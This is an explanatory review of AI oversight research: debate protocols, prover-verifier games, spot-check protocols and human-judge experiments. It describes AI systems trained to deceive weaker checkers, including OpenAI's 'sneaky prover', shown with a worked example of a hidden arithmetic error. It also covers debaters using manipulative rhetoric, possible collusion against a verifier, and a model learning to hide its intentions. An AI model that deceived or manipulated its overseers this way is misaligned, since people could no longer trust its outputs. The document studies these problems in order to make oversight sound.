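Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. The majority changes only if at least 17 of those answers are wrong, so Bob can give each of the 66 answers a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. With more papers and the same two-thirds share, the total approaches 4. If the aggregator is "all must be true" and Alice says that all 99 parts are true, any single part is a sensitive set, so every part needs a weight of 1 and the total equals the number of parts.

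| Aggregator for 99 parts | Alice's answers | Errors needed to reverse the result | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | All true | 50 of the 99 | About 2 |
| Majority | 66 true | 17 of the 66 | About 3.9 |
| Majority | 50 true | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| All must be true | All true | 1 of the 99 | 99 |
| All must be true | 1 false, 98 true | The one she calls false | 1 |

The last row is easy because Alice has named the only part that matters, and Bob picks it. Sensitivity therefore depends on her answers as well as on the rule. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a split is *ρ*-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most *ρ*, so the new protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate.

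### Why Bob catches a false claim

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false and her split passes both checks. Let *B* be the set of parts she answered wrongly.

*B* cannot be empty. If all her answers to the parts were right, the aggregator would return the right answer to the claim, but it returns her wrong answer. *B* is also sensitive, because reversing her answers to exactly the parts in *B* would make every answer right and so reverse the result. The weights in *B* therefore add up to at least 1. The total weight of all the parts is at most *ρ*, since Bob let the split pass. He picks each part with probability equal to its share of the total, so he picks a part in *B* with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

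The debate then continues with another answer of Alice's that is false, and the same reasoning applies. It applies whatever happened in earlier rounds, so she gains nothing by adapting to Bob's choices. After *d* rounds, the leaf is one that she has answered wrongly with probability at least

(1/*ρ*) × (1/*ρ*) × … × (1/*ρ*) = *ρ*^(−*d*),

and the person at the leaf will contradict her. If she fails a check along the way, she loses sooner.

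A tree with 99 parts per claim and three levels of splitting has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If *ρ* is 4, one run of the debate catches a false main claim with probability at least 1/64. Provided that the people at the leaves never make mistakes, an honest Alice with splits this stable wins every run, so a single loss is enough to reject the claim. The chance of missing a false claim in *n* runs is at most (63/64)^*n*, which falls below 5% at 191 runs. People therefore answer at most 191 narrow queries about an argument with nearly a million leaves. Alice gives 99 answers at each of the three levels, which makes 297 per run and fewer than 57,000 over all the runs.

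Bob has to understand the aggregator well enough to work out the weights, but he doesn't have to know which parts are true. Working out the weights is easy for a majority vote and can be harder for an irregular rule. One strategy works against every Alice here, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's strategy has to fit the particular Alice he faces.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
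|---|---|---|
| Who picks the part to pursue | Alice | Bob, by a weighted draw |
| What Bob provides | Probabilities for Alice's parts | A calculation of how sensitive her split is |
| Human answers per run | One | At most one |
| Soundness | On average over many questions, for a Bob matched to this Alice | On each question, against any Alice, with enough runs |
| True claims that may lose | Those Alice cannot support with a stable argument | The same |

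### Long chains of deduction

The 191 runs are not far from the fewest possible. Li and colleagues prove that if every split in a tree with *d* levels has a fractional block sensitivity of at least *ρ*, any procedure that can learn human judgements only by asking for them needs a number of answers proportional to *ρ*^*d*. Being right 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, takes at least 0.9 × *ρ*^*d* answers. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, the minimum is 58.

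The proof lets the checker see the whole tree, talk to Alice and choose each question after hearing the previous answer. Even so, if the checker asks only *m* questions, some set of leaves determines the result but has a probability of at most *m*/*ρ*^*d* of being visited. Changing the answers at those leaves would reverse the truth of the main claim, and the checker would usually notice no difference. The proof requires every leaf to be a different question.

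If all 970,299 leaves of a tree must be true, one false leaf reverses the result. A checker needs at least 873,000 answers to be right 95% of the time, which is nearly as much work as reading everything. The way Alice arranges such an argument makes no difference. A proof with 1,024 steps has a *ρ*^*d* of 1,024 whether she halves it ten times or splits it into 32 parts and each of those into 32 more.

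This lower bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where one human answer can settle a dispute over a transcript of any length. The bound treats Bob and the judge as a single checker, so it also counts the answers that Bob predicts for himself. Doubly-efficient debate needs few human answers because Bob goes through the entire argument. He could do that for a million leaves, but an argument that splits into 99 parts at each of ten levels has about 9 × 10¹⁹. Sampling with *ρ* = 4 would still need about three million runs for 95% confidence on a tree that deep.

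Li and colleagues defend excluding fragile arguments by saying that we should distrust any argument that depends on fuzzy human judgement at every step and fails if one step is wrong. They are partly right, because if each of 100 necessary steps is independently 99% likely to be right, the whole chain has only a 37% chance of being right. But a mathematician may have good reason to be far more than 99% confident in each step of a proof, and the protocol would still reject the proof.

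Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove their mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the fuzzier ones. A long legal argument would suit neither method, since every step may be necessary and no computer can check any of them.

The lower bound could fail if a protocol knew more about human judgement than people's answers reveal, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgement. They leave open whether Bob could get further by exploiting Alice's limited computing power. (*How to Avoid Debate* relies on a similar tolerance for errors and needs only one prover.)

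### An attempt to train the debaters

Like the theorems about doubly-efficient debate, these theorems don't show that training will find the good strategies. Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate and report in *When Debate Fails* that the models learned almost nothing.

Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model. They debated questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test in which each question is about a passage of several thousand words. Alice defended a proposed answer and split it into subclaims. Two commercial AI models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the leaves in place of people, and a majority vote over several checks decided each leaf.

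Training ran for up to 100 iterations. Each iteration updated Bob's model to bring his probabilities closer to the AI judges' answers. Every fifth iteration also updated Alice's model, using reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The theory calls for updating Bob more often so that Alice always faces a strong opponent.

Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. The KL divergence, which measures how far her outputs had moved from the original model's, remained almost flat, so she was playing much as she had before training. When Guan and Hou also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, Bob's errors still fluctuated heavily and Alice's reward hovered near zero. The largest model took four days to complete 120 iterations.

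In one transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the leaf was not directly related to that subclaim. Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although he could read the passage. Alice's splitting and Bob's estimates were too poor for the incentives to matter much.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. They argue that gradient-based training does not lead models to the equilibrium the theory describes. The similar results at three model sizes are some evidence for this, but even the largest model is small. Guan and Hou list model scale and computing power first among their limitations, and they also call for more advanced models when they discuss the transcript.

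The flat KL divergence is a further reason for doubt. Alice's model received at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, and these barely changed it, so the experiment can't show how the game's incentives would change her behavior if she learned more. Too few updates, too strong a penalty or a noisy reward could each produce the same result, and the experiment does not distinguish these from a fault in the protocol.

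The set-up also did not meet the theorem's conditions. Guan and Hou took majority votes at the leaves to reflect the stability requirement, but repeated checks only make the judges' answers less noisy. Stability is about how much errors in a claim's parts affect the claim itself, and nothing in the training made Alice's splits stable, or even relevant. The experiment did not test obfuscation, because the debate trees were shallow and no questions contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Guan and Hou recommend first making the leaf judges reliable, then training Bob on well-formed subclaims before he faces an Alice who is learning, and trying deep trees with hidden flaws only after those steps work.

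## Prover-verifier games and proofs with a single prover

Debate protects against false claims only if Bob can find Alice's mistakes, and the models in Guan and Hou's experiment never learned to do that. Other methods have no second debater. In a **prover-verifier game**, a single untrusted prover offers evidence for an answer, and a weaker but trusted verifier accepts or rejects it without being told where to look for a mistake. The verifier can be a fixed program, but researchers have often used a small neural network, which has to learn how to check evidence.

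*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed the game and tried it on small tasks. In one, the verifier has to say whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and the prover sends it a pair of coordinates. If there is a plus, the prover sends its position and the verifier accepts. If there is none, the prover sends the position of whatever looks most like a plus, and the verifier rejects it.

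Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if the claim is false. Their rewards therefore align when the claim is true and conflict when it is false. Anil and colleagues chose these rewards to match completeness and soundness.

A prover that always cooperates would train the verifier poorly, because the two networks could learn a code in which the top left corner means "yes" and the verifier never needs to check the image. Any prover could then get a "yes" by using the code. In the 2021 simulations, verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive, while those trained with untrusted provers learned sensible checks. These checks still worked when the researchers froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages to fool it.

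### Who commits first

The outcome also depends on which network has to commit to a strategy first. (This is separate from the order of speaking, since the prover always sends its message before the verifier answers.) Anil and colleagues compared eight arrangements, which differ in who commits first and in when the networks learn which example they face:

| Who commits first | When the example arrives | Result |
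|---|---|---|
| Verifier | After the verifier commits | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |
| Both at once | After both commit | Good equilibria exist, but so do bad ones in which the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover | After both commit | The prover gives away no information |
| Either, or both at once | Before the verifier commits | The verifier can adopt "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right for that example |

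A prover that commits first does best by being uninformative. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". Suppose half of the claims are true. If the prover's messages are useless, the verifier gives every claim a 50% chance of being true, and the average penalty is 0.69. If the messages help the verifier give true claims a 90% chance and false ones 10%, the average penalty rises to 1.20, because the prover loses more on the false claims than it gains on the true ones.

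If the verifier commits to its rule first, the prover can exploit any weakness in it, so the verifier's best choice is a rule without weaknesses. Anil and colleagues prove this assuming that such a rule exists and the verifier can choose it. The proof does not show that training will find the rule. Their only convergence result for gradient-based training covers a toy problem with a one-bit input, and when the verifier commits first, it holds only from starting points near the solution.

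### Legibility training at OpenAI

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They wanted solutions to be **legible**, meaning that a reader can follow them well enough to notice any error.

Researchers at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get correct answers to grade-school word problems. It became good at this, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. OpenAI reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors assessing these highly optimised solutions as they did assessing less optimised ones.

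In the game, the prover is a single large model that plays two roles, depending on its instructions. The **helpful prover** should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and the **sneaky prover** should write an incorrect one that also convinces it. The verifier in the main experiment was a model with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round of training has three steps:

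1. The researchers train a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train a new prover by reinforcement learning against this verifier, with both roles equally common.
3. They add the new prover's solutions to the next verifier's training data.

An answer key determines which solutions are correct, so nobody has to judge anything during training.

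In the version of the prover's reward that worked best, the prover receives a fixed penalty for any solution that convinces the verifier less than the prover's average attempt at the same problem. A more convincing solution earns its score if it suits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and loses that amount if it doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave a fixed penalty to every solution that didn't suit the role. The two roles then developed distinct styles, so a verifier can do well on such data by recognising the style, without learning to find errors.

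The size of the verifier mattered too. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute was so weak that nonsense could convince it. When one problem asked for the age of Shawna's father, which is 45, the prover wrote paragraph after paragraph about introducing "useful notations" and concluded that he paid 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, possibly because a sneaky prover of the same size can easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

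Verifiers of intermediate size became more robust. The researchers tested this by training new provers solely to attack them, in three ways. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Two of the three attacks still worked until the fifth round against the smaller verifier from the main experiment. The tests covered only a few kinds of attack, so they don't establish soundness, which by definition requires the verifier to resist every possible prover.

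### What the human readers did

Kirchner and colleagues involved people only after training. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution as correct or incorrect, and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and did not learn whether their judgements were right. The researchers excluded problems for which a model produced only correct or only incorrect solutions, and four contractors who did no better than chance.

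The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those from the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The helpful prover also solved substantially more problems than the original model, but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a **legibility tax**.

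For these judgements, each contractor read a whole solution and decided whether it was right, and no one answered narrower questions about it. Legibility training is meant to make that overall judgement easier, whereas the debate protocols are meant to replace it with small, checkable questions.

A narrow query could have exposed the error in one of the sneaky prover's solutions. In the problem, two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost equally. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution adds up the areas correctly but then divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25. It rounds this up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each should pay $75. A person could check that division in a few seconds, but someone must first pick it out, and the game has no Bob to do so. The verifier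 gives the whole solution a single score.

Flaws of this kind became more common with training. When GPT-4 rated the sneaky solutions piece by piece, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low, so the errors were increasingly confined to one bad step in an otherwise sound solution. Contractors also became worse at spotting the errors, although this comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could explain some of the decline.

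The main result is more reliable, and Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to a small model carried over to people. But they tested it on easy, fairly standardised problems that most adults could solve in a few minutes. The 45-second limit stood in for the difficulty of judging expert work, though it may measure how quickly people read a solution more than whether they could find a subtle error in work beyond their ability.

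### Lowering the legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their set-up inflated the tax, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation to the reader. They suggested letting one model reason in any form and training another to turn the result into a clear proof. They also worried that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks could teach it to hide its intentions.

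*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) takes up the suggestion. Its method trains a solver only for correct answers, then leaves it unchanged. A separate "translator" model learns to restate the solver's solutions in a form that a weaker system can check. Training for clarity therefore can't make the solver less accurate, although the translator may still fail to find a checkable version of a good solution. The translation may not describe how the solver reached its answer. This is no problem if the reader only wants to know whether the answer is right, and Kirchner and colleagues define legibility in those terms.

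Other researchers have replaced the learned verifier with an exact one. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced **self-proving models** in 2024. Such a model answers a question and then exchanges messages with a verifier to prove that the answer is correct. As Chen and colleagues describe them, soundness holds in the usual sense, but completeness holds only on average across questions. A user can therefore trust an answer that passes, but the model may sometimes fail to prove a correct one. Li and colleagues place Hammond and Adam-Day's work on neural interactive proofs in the same line of research, which uses single-prover proofs mainly to check whether an AI system's output is correct.

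Self-proving models are for computations that already have interactive proofs. Unlike the "clear" flaw that raters were asked about, the greatest common divisor of two numbers has an exact definition, so a program can test whether an answer is right.

### Why one prover is not enough for a black box

A single prover can convince a fast verifier of any true claim in PSPACE, the same class that Irving and colleagues reached with two debaters. The second debater, Bob, therefore seems necessary only when a person has to answer one of the questions.

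The single-prover proof turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 means true and 0 means false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These expressions agree with the logical ones for 0 and 1, but they also have values for other numbers. If *x* is 3 and *y* is 5, "*x* or *y*" comes to 1 − (−2)(−4) = −7. (The actual proof uses a finite number system in which arithmetic wraps round, so the values cannot grow without limit.)

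A value of −7 has no logical meaning, but it helps the verifier catch lies. A false claim about a logical formula may differ from the truth for only one combination of 0s and 1s out of billions, so a random check would almost certainly miss it. But two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree at no more than 10 points. If the prover states the wrong polynomial and the verifier tests it at a random point out of a million, the chance of missing the lie is at most 1 in 100,000.

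Suppose the formula includes the raters' answers about studies. A study reaches the raters as text, which a computer stores as 0s and 1s. To use the arithmetic, the verifier would need the raters' opinion of a "study" in which one of those bits is 3 and another is 5. No such study exists, and human judgement has no formula from which the verifier could calculate an answer.

A theorem **relativises** if it still holds when everyone can consult the same black box. The debate theorem for PSPACE relativises, unlike the corresponding single-prover theorem. In a debate, Alice and Bob fill in the variables with ordinary 0s and 1s, so when the verifier consults the raters, it asks about a real study. The verifier does not need random points, because Bob leads it to the error. Chen and colleagues quote a rule from UK AISI's alignment team that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant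 to AI safety. This rule is reasonable where people supply the answers, but it would be too strict for tasks that an exact program can check.

A cleverer proof can't remove the obstacle altogether, because no efficient single-prover protocol works for every computation that consults a black box (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan 2025, cited by Chen and colleagues). One example is the contract that is acceptable only if raters would approve all of its 1,000 passages. If they would reject just one, a verifier without Bob to point it out would have to ask raters about 950 of the passages to be 95% sure of including it.

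### Spot checks on a robust computation

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by excluding computations like that one. They call a computation ***ε*-robust** if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction *ε* of the black box's answers change. (If a changed answer leads to different questions later, correct answers to those questions do not count as changes.) The contract is not robust, because one answer can reverse the result. A review that draws on 10,000 judgements is 1%-robust if its conclusion would be the same with any 100 of them changed.

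If Alice wants to pass off a false result of a robust computation, she has to lie about more than a fraction *ε* of the answers, and random spot checks can catch that many lies. The simplest of the protocols works like this:

1. Alice carries out the computation and lists every question to a person, with the answer she predicts.
2. She sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list, made with a cryptographic hash. She can't afterwards change an entry without the verifier noticing.
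3. She proves that she has a list with this fingerprint, and that the computation asks exactly those questions and returns "yes" if it receives those answers.
4. The verifier picks 2/*ε* entries at random. Alice reveals them, and people answer the questions.
5. The verifier accepts if every human answer matches Alice's.

Single-prover methods work for the proof in step 3 because it takes the listed answers as given. People are involved only in step 4, where each answers a narrow, randomly chosen question.

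If *ε* is 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions. If more than 1% of Alice's answers are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. About 300 questions would bring this below 5%. The number doesn't depend on the computation's length, so 200 answers are enough for 10,000 judgements or for ten million. The caffeine review has only 160 leaves, so sampling wouldn't reduce the work, and people could answer them all.

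Chen and colleagues give four protocols. The number of human answers depends on the computation and on how powerful a cheating prover may be:

| The computation | Provers it is secure against | Human answers | When *ε* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, and no question depends on an earlier answer | Any | Order 1/*ε* | About 100, before constants and logarithms |
| Robust, with questions in *d* successive levels | Any | Order *d*/*ε* | About 100 for each level, before constants and logarithms |
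| Robust, with or without levels | Those with limited computing time | 2/*ε* | 200 |
| Any, if the black box is a low-degree polynomial | Those with limited computing time | 1 | 1 |

The levels matter because later questions depend on earlier answers, and a correct answer to the wrong question is of little use. Suppose the plan asks raters which studies are sound, and then whether the sound studies disagree with one another. To check an answer at the second level, the verifier must know that Alice listed the right studies, which depends on the first-level answers. Alice could change those earlier answers to suit the check unless she had already committed to them. The protocols for two or more levels that hold against any prover therefore have her send a checksum of each level's questions and answers at the start, and then check the levels one at a time.

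The protocols that use cryptography take less work, but they rely on Alice being unable to find two different lists with the same fingerprint. If she could, she could show the verifier whichever list passed.

The protocol in the last row of the table needs only one question because it relies on the same arithmetic that fails for raters. Alice commits to two polynomials, one that lists the questions and one that lists the answers. The verifier picks a random point, consults the black box there once, and compares the result with Alice's answer. This requires a black box that can answer at any point, including points that correspond to no real question. Chen and colleagues have databases in mind, since one can extend any table of 0s and 1s to a polynomial. They present the protocol as a first step towards black boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn. The protocol does not cover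 human judgement unless someone finds a polynomial that reproduces that judgement.

### How many tasks are robust

Like Li and colleagues, Chen and colleagues argue that a result shouldn't depend on a few human answers. They add that redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, can often make a plan robust.

Redundancy helps less here than it did in doubly-efficient debate. Suppose the plan asks 101 raters about each of the contract's 1,000 passages, and all 101,000 answers are approvals. Alice can reverse the result by changing 51 answers about one passage, which is about 0.05% of the total. The protocol would then need about 4,000 human answers, far fewer than 101,000 but four times as many as having one person read each passage. Asking more raters wouldn't reduce the 4,000, because a majority on one passage would still be about 0.05% of all the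 answers. If the raters were almost evenly split on some passage, changing one or two answers could be enough to reverse the result.

In doubly-efficient debate, the same 101 raters kept *K* low because the Lipschitz condition only has to limit the effect of errors too small for Bob to object to. If Alice misstated all the answers about one passage, Bob would object there. A robust computation, by contrast, has to withstand errors of any size, wherever Alice puts them.

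Uniform spot checks also treat every question alike. If raters in the caffeine review must judge whether final exams are an acceptable measure of learning, and a "no" would stop the review, that one answer can reverse the result and the review isn't robust. Li and colleagues' protocol lets Bob check important parts more often. They describe Chen and colleagues' condition, applied to a single split, as a special case of their limit on sensitivity in which every part has the same weight.

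Nobody has yet measured how many real oversight tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether their protocols can run efficiently in practice.

### The case against Bob, and a reply

Chen and colleagues give three reasons to do without the second debater. Debate requires that training gives both AI systems the right incentives, that the systems have equal abilities, and that one of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues worry most about the last requirement, because it relies on Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

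Supporters of debate have partial answers. A developer can get equal abilities by using two copies of one system, as Irving assumes, though copies may share blind spots. Irving would also let Bob see Alice's reasoning or context so that she can't hide things from him.

Debate's theorems show that an honest strategy wins, without assuming that either system is honest. Li and colleagues prove that in their protocol this strategy is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. Rewarding debaters for winning therefore encourages honesty, but this works only if training finds the honest strategy and the two systems don't cooperate against the verifier.

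With a single prover, soundness doesn't depend on any AI system behaving well. If Alice has learned to lie, the spot checks will probably catch her, and nobody has to train an opponent. Completeness still depends on her training, because a true claim passes only if she predicts people's answers correctly. One mismatch in 200 is enough for rejection, so the protocol also assumes that people give consistent answers.

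| | Doubly-efficient debate, with consistent human answers | Spot checks with a single prover |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question that a person answers | Bob | A random draw |
| Human answers per run | At most one | 2/*ε* |
| If one wrong answer can reverse the result | Still one answer | Nearly as many as the computation uses |
| What soundness relies on | An honest Bob who can redo the computation | A robust computation, and a prover that can't break the cryptography |

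Chen and colleagues also require the verifier to have an explicit description of the whole computation before the protocol starts. In the caffeine review, the researcher's plan is this description. Li and colleagues' debaters need only an agreed aggregator, and Alice can work out how to divide the question as she goes. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a single prover could be held to account on a task that people don't know how to describe.

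## Whether people judge small questions more reliably than whole arguments

Debates and spot checks both end with people answering questions, and the theorems assume those answers are correct. The case for narrow queries therefore depends on people answering them well, or at least better than they would judge the whole argument. Proponents hope that a short question gives a debater less room for rhetoric, takes less expertise to answer and gets the same answer from different people. Even then, people may answer wrongly, because a question free of rhetoric can still be too hard for them, and raters who agree can all be making the same mistake. Most experiments with human judges have asked only for overall verdicts, so they show how much room there is for improvement but not whether smaller questions would bring it.

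### How well people judge whole debates

In early experiments in 2022, short debates about QuALITY passages did not make judges more accurate, according to the history in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

Later experiments let the debaters quote from a text that the judge could not read. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hired competitive debaters from New York University to argue about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. One debater defended the right answer to a question about the story, and the other defended a wrong one. The judge knew that their quotations were genuine. Other judges heard a single **consultant**, who had an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

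Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the 2023 researchers calls these results positive but notes that reading comprehension is only one domain. Researchers at DeepMind then tried tasks without a hidden text, using weaker language models as judges, and did not get positive results.

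Part of the benefit may therefore come from access to evidence. Genuine quotations also spare the judge the small question of whether the story contains the quoted words.

Two follow-up studies with human judges used subjects on which people already held mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* used ten little-known technologies, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Its two debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each had three turns of up to 100 words.

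| Experiment | Accuracy after a debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, hidden stories | 84% | 74% after a consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | 88% | 60% without help |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, COVID-19 | 70.1%, a gain of 6.9 points | A loss of 1.3 points after a consultancy |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, new technologies | 57.6%, up from 41.3% | 48.8% after a consultancy, down from 51.3% |

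Taken alone, the 57.6% in the last row is hard to distinguish from guessing. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% were right after reading it. Debate seems to have helped, but nearly four in ten judges were still wrong.

Comparing debate with consultancy may overstate how well debate works. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the judge hears only the wrong side in half of consultancies. Debate can do better simply because the judge always hears the right side too.

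In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them talk to a language model that had answered 75% of the questions correctly when asked directly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be chance. Reading both arguments helped on the questions the model had got wrong, but neither group did better than the model alone.

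### Rhetoric

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested directly whether style can sway a debate judge. The Brown University researchers used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original story had believed guilty. Both models could use only facts from the story, which the judge never saw. Each model spoke three times, first presenting facts that favoured its side, then making its argument and finally rebutting its opponent.

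The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in a manipulative style and left the other side's words alone. They tried four styles:

- **Anchoring** organises the later argument around facts that the debater presented at the start.
- **Verbosity** uses far more words and detail than the argument needs.
- **Fallacy** relies on bad reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
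- **Jargon** uses technical or legal language to sound authoritative.

Each style appeared on both sides of each story in two versions, which made 64 debates. One unaltered debate per story brought the total to 68.

Liu and colleagues analysed the choices of 369 people who each judged one debate. On average, a manipulative style shifted choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone, since only about 75 people judged debates in each style. The verbose debaters also gave an extra supporting reason, so their result does not measure style alone.

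When the first speaker used a manipulative style, 66.9% of judges sided with the first speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The 8.6-point average is half of that gap. But in the unaltered debates 70.8% sided with the first speaker, so manipulation did not seem to help the first speaker. Only 72 people judged unaltered debates, which is too few to tell whether the difference between 70.8% and 66.9% is more than chance.

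Liu and colleagues also had six language models judge each rewritten debate, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points are therefore not an estimate for ordinary debates. The selection is not entirely artificial, because a debater trained to win would also keep whatever works on its judge. But the researchers told these debaters to use the styles, and did not test whether training would produce the same behaviour.

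Judges reported biased arguing in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the unaltered ones, and only 30% could say which side had been manipulative. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. This did not make them better at finding the culprit, because the manipulated side was right half the time. Judges of the manipulated debates named the culprit about 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

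Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But each story kept the same order throughout, so the first figure comes from two stories and the second from the other two. The culprit may have been easier to spot in the first pair.

None of the participants answered a small question, so the study can't show that small questions would have reduced the shift, though one result hints that they might. Of the people who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on such things as motive or opportunity. But they chose what to focus on, and the debates with good physical evidence may have been the easy ones. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether judges do better if they assess the evidence,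 the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide.

A length limit would prevent verbosity, and a judge who sees only one entry would not see most attempts at anchoring, but debaters could still use jargon. In the caffeine review, a debater could say that more students dropped out of the caffeine group, or that "differential attrition compromises internal validity". Both describe the same fact, but the second sounds like a serious flaw even if only two extra students left. A judge who sees nothing else is exposed to fewer impressive-sounding claims, but also has less information to check whether the flaw is serious.

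### Expertise

Deciding whether one trial has a clear flaw takes less knowledge than reviewing a literature, but a short question can still take a lot of work to answer. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check single sentences from AI-written research reports. The specialists were doctoral-level researchers, each with a first-author publication in the field of the reports they checked. Out of six reports, they chose the three they felt most confident about.

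A quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made some of these by introducing an error into a real sentence, such as reversing cause and effect or attributing a finding to the wrong source. The specialists knew about the tests and knew they had to pass them to receive full payment, but they classified only 60.8% of the test sentences correctly.

This result is worse than it sounds because four fifths of the test sentences were unsupported. If the scoring only separated supported sentences from unsupported ones, a specialist who rejected every sentence would have judged about 80% of them correctly. The specialists must have accepted many false statements in their own field.

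Huang and colleagues then had an AI system check the same kind of sentence and give its evidence whenever its answer differed from the current label. The specialist's new task was to compare the system's reasons with the existing ones and decide which were better. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, accuracy on the test sentences reached 90.9%.

A specialist who checks a claim alone has to find the relevant papers, and Huang and colleagues say that verifying a single claim can take hours. The task is much closer to a narrow query when somebody else has already found the evidence and says exactly what is wrong. Debate needs Bob to do this by giving the judge an objection along with the passage that supports it.

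The improvement could have other causes, though. The AI systems grew stronger from round to round, so specialists who simply deferred to them would also have become more accurate. Huang and colleagues did not randomly assign some specialists to work alone for all four rounds. They also did not have a system argue for the wrong label to win, as a dishonest Bob would.

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues came closer to a randomised test of small questions. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of smaller questions to look into.

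One of the 48 questions asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in whether they used *klaku* or *krixa*. The list of suggestions included finding out exactly what each word means, which is a very narrow question. It also included checking the phrase for "at the funeral", looking for a better translation that was not among the options, and considering idioms.

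The lists did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. Both groups could have scored 75% by accepting GPT-4's answer every time. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse, at 72% against 74%. The second wave, which had different instructions and paid a bonus for correct answers, showed no significant difference. In both groups, people's research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong.

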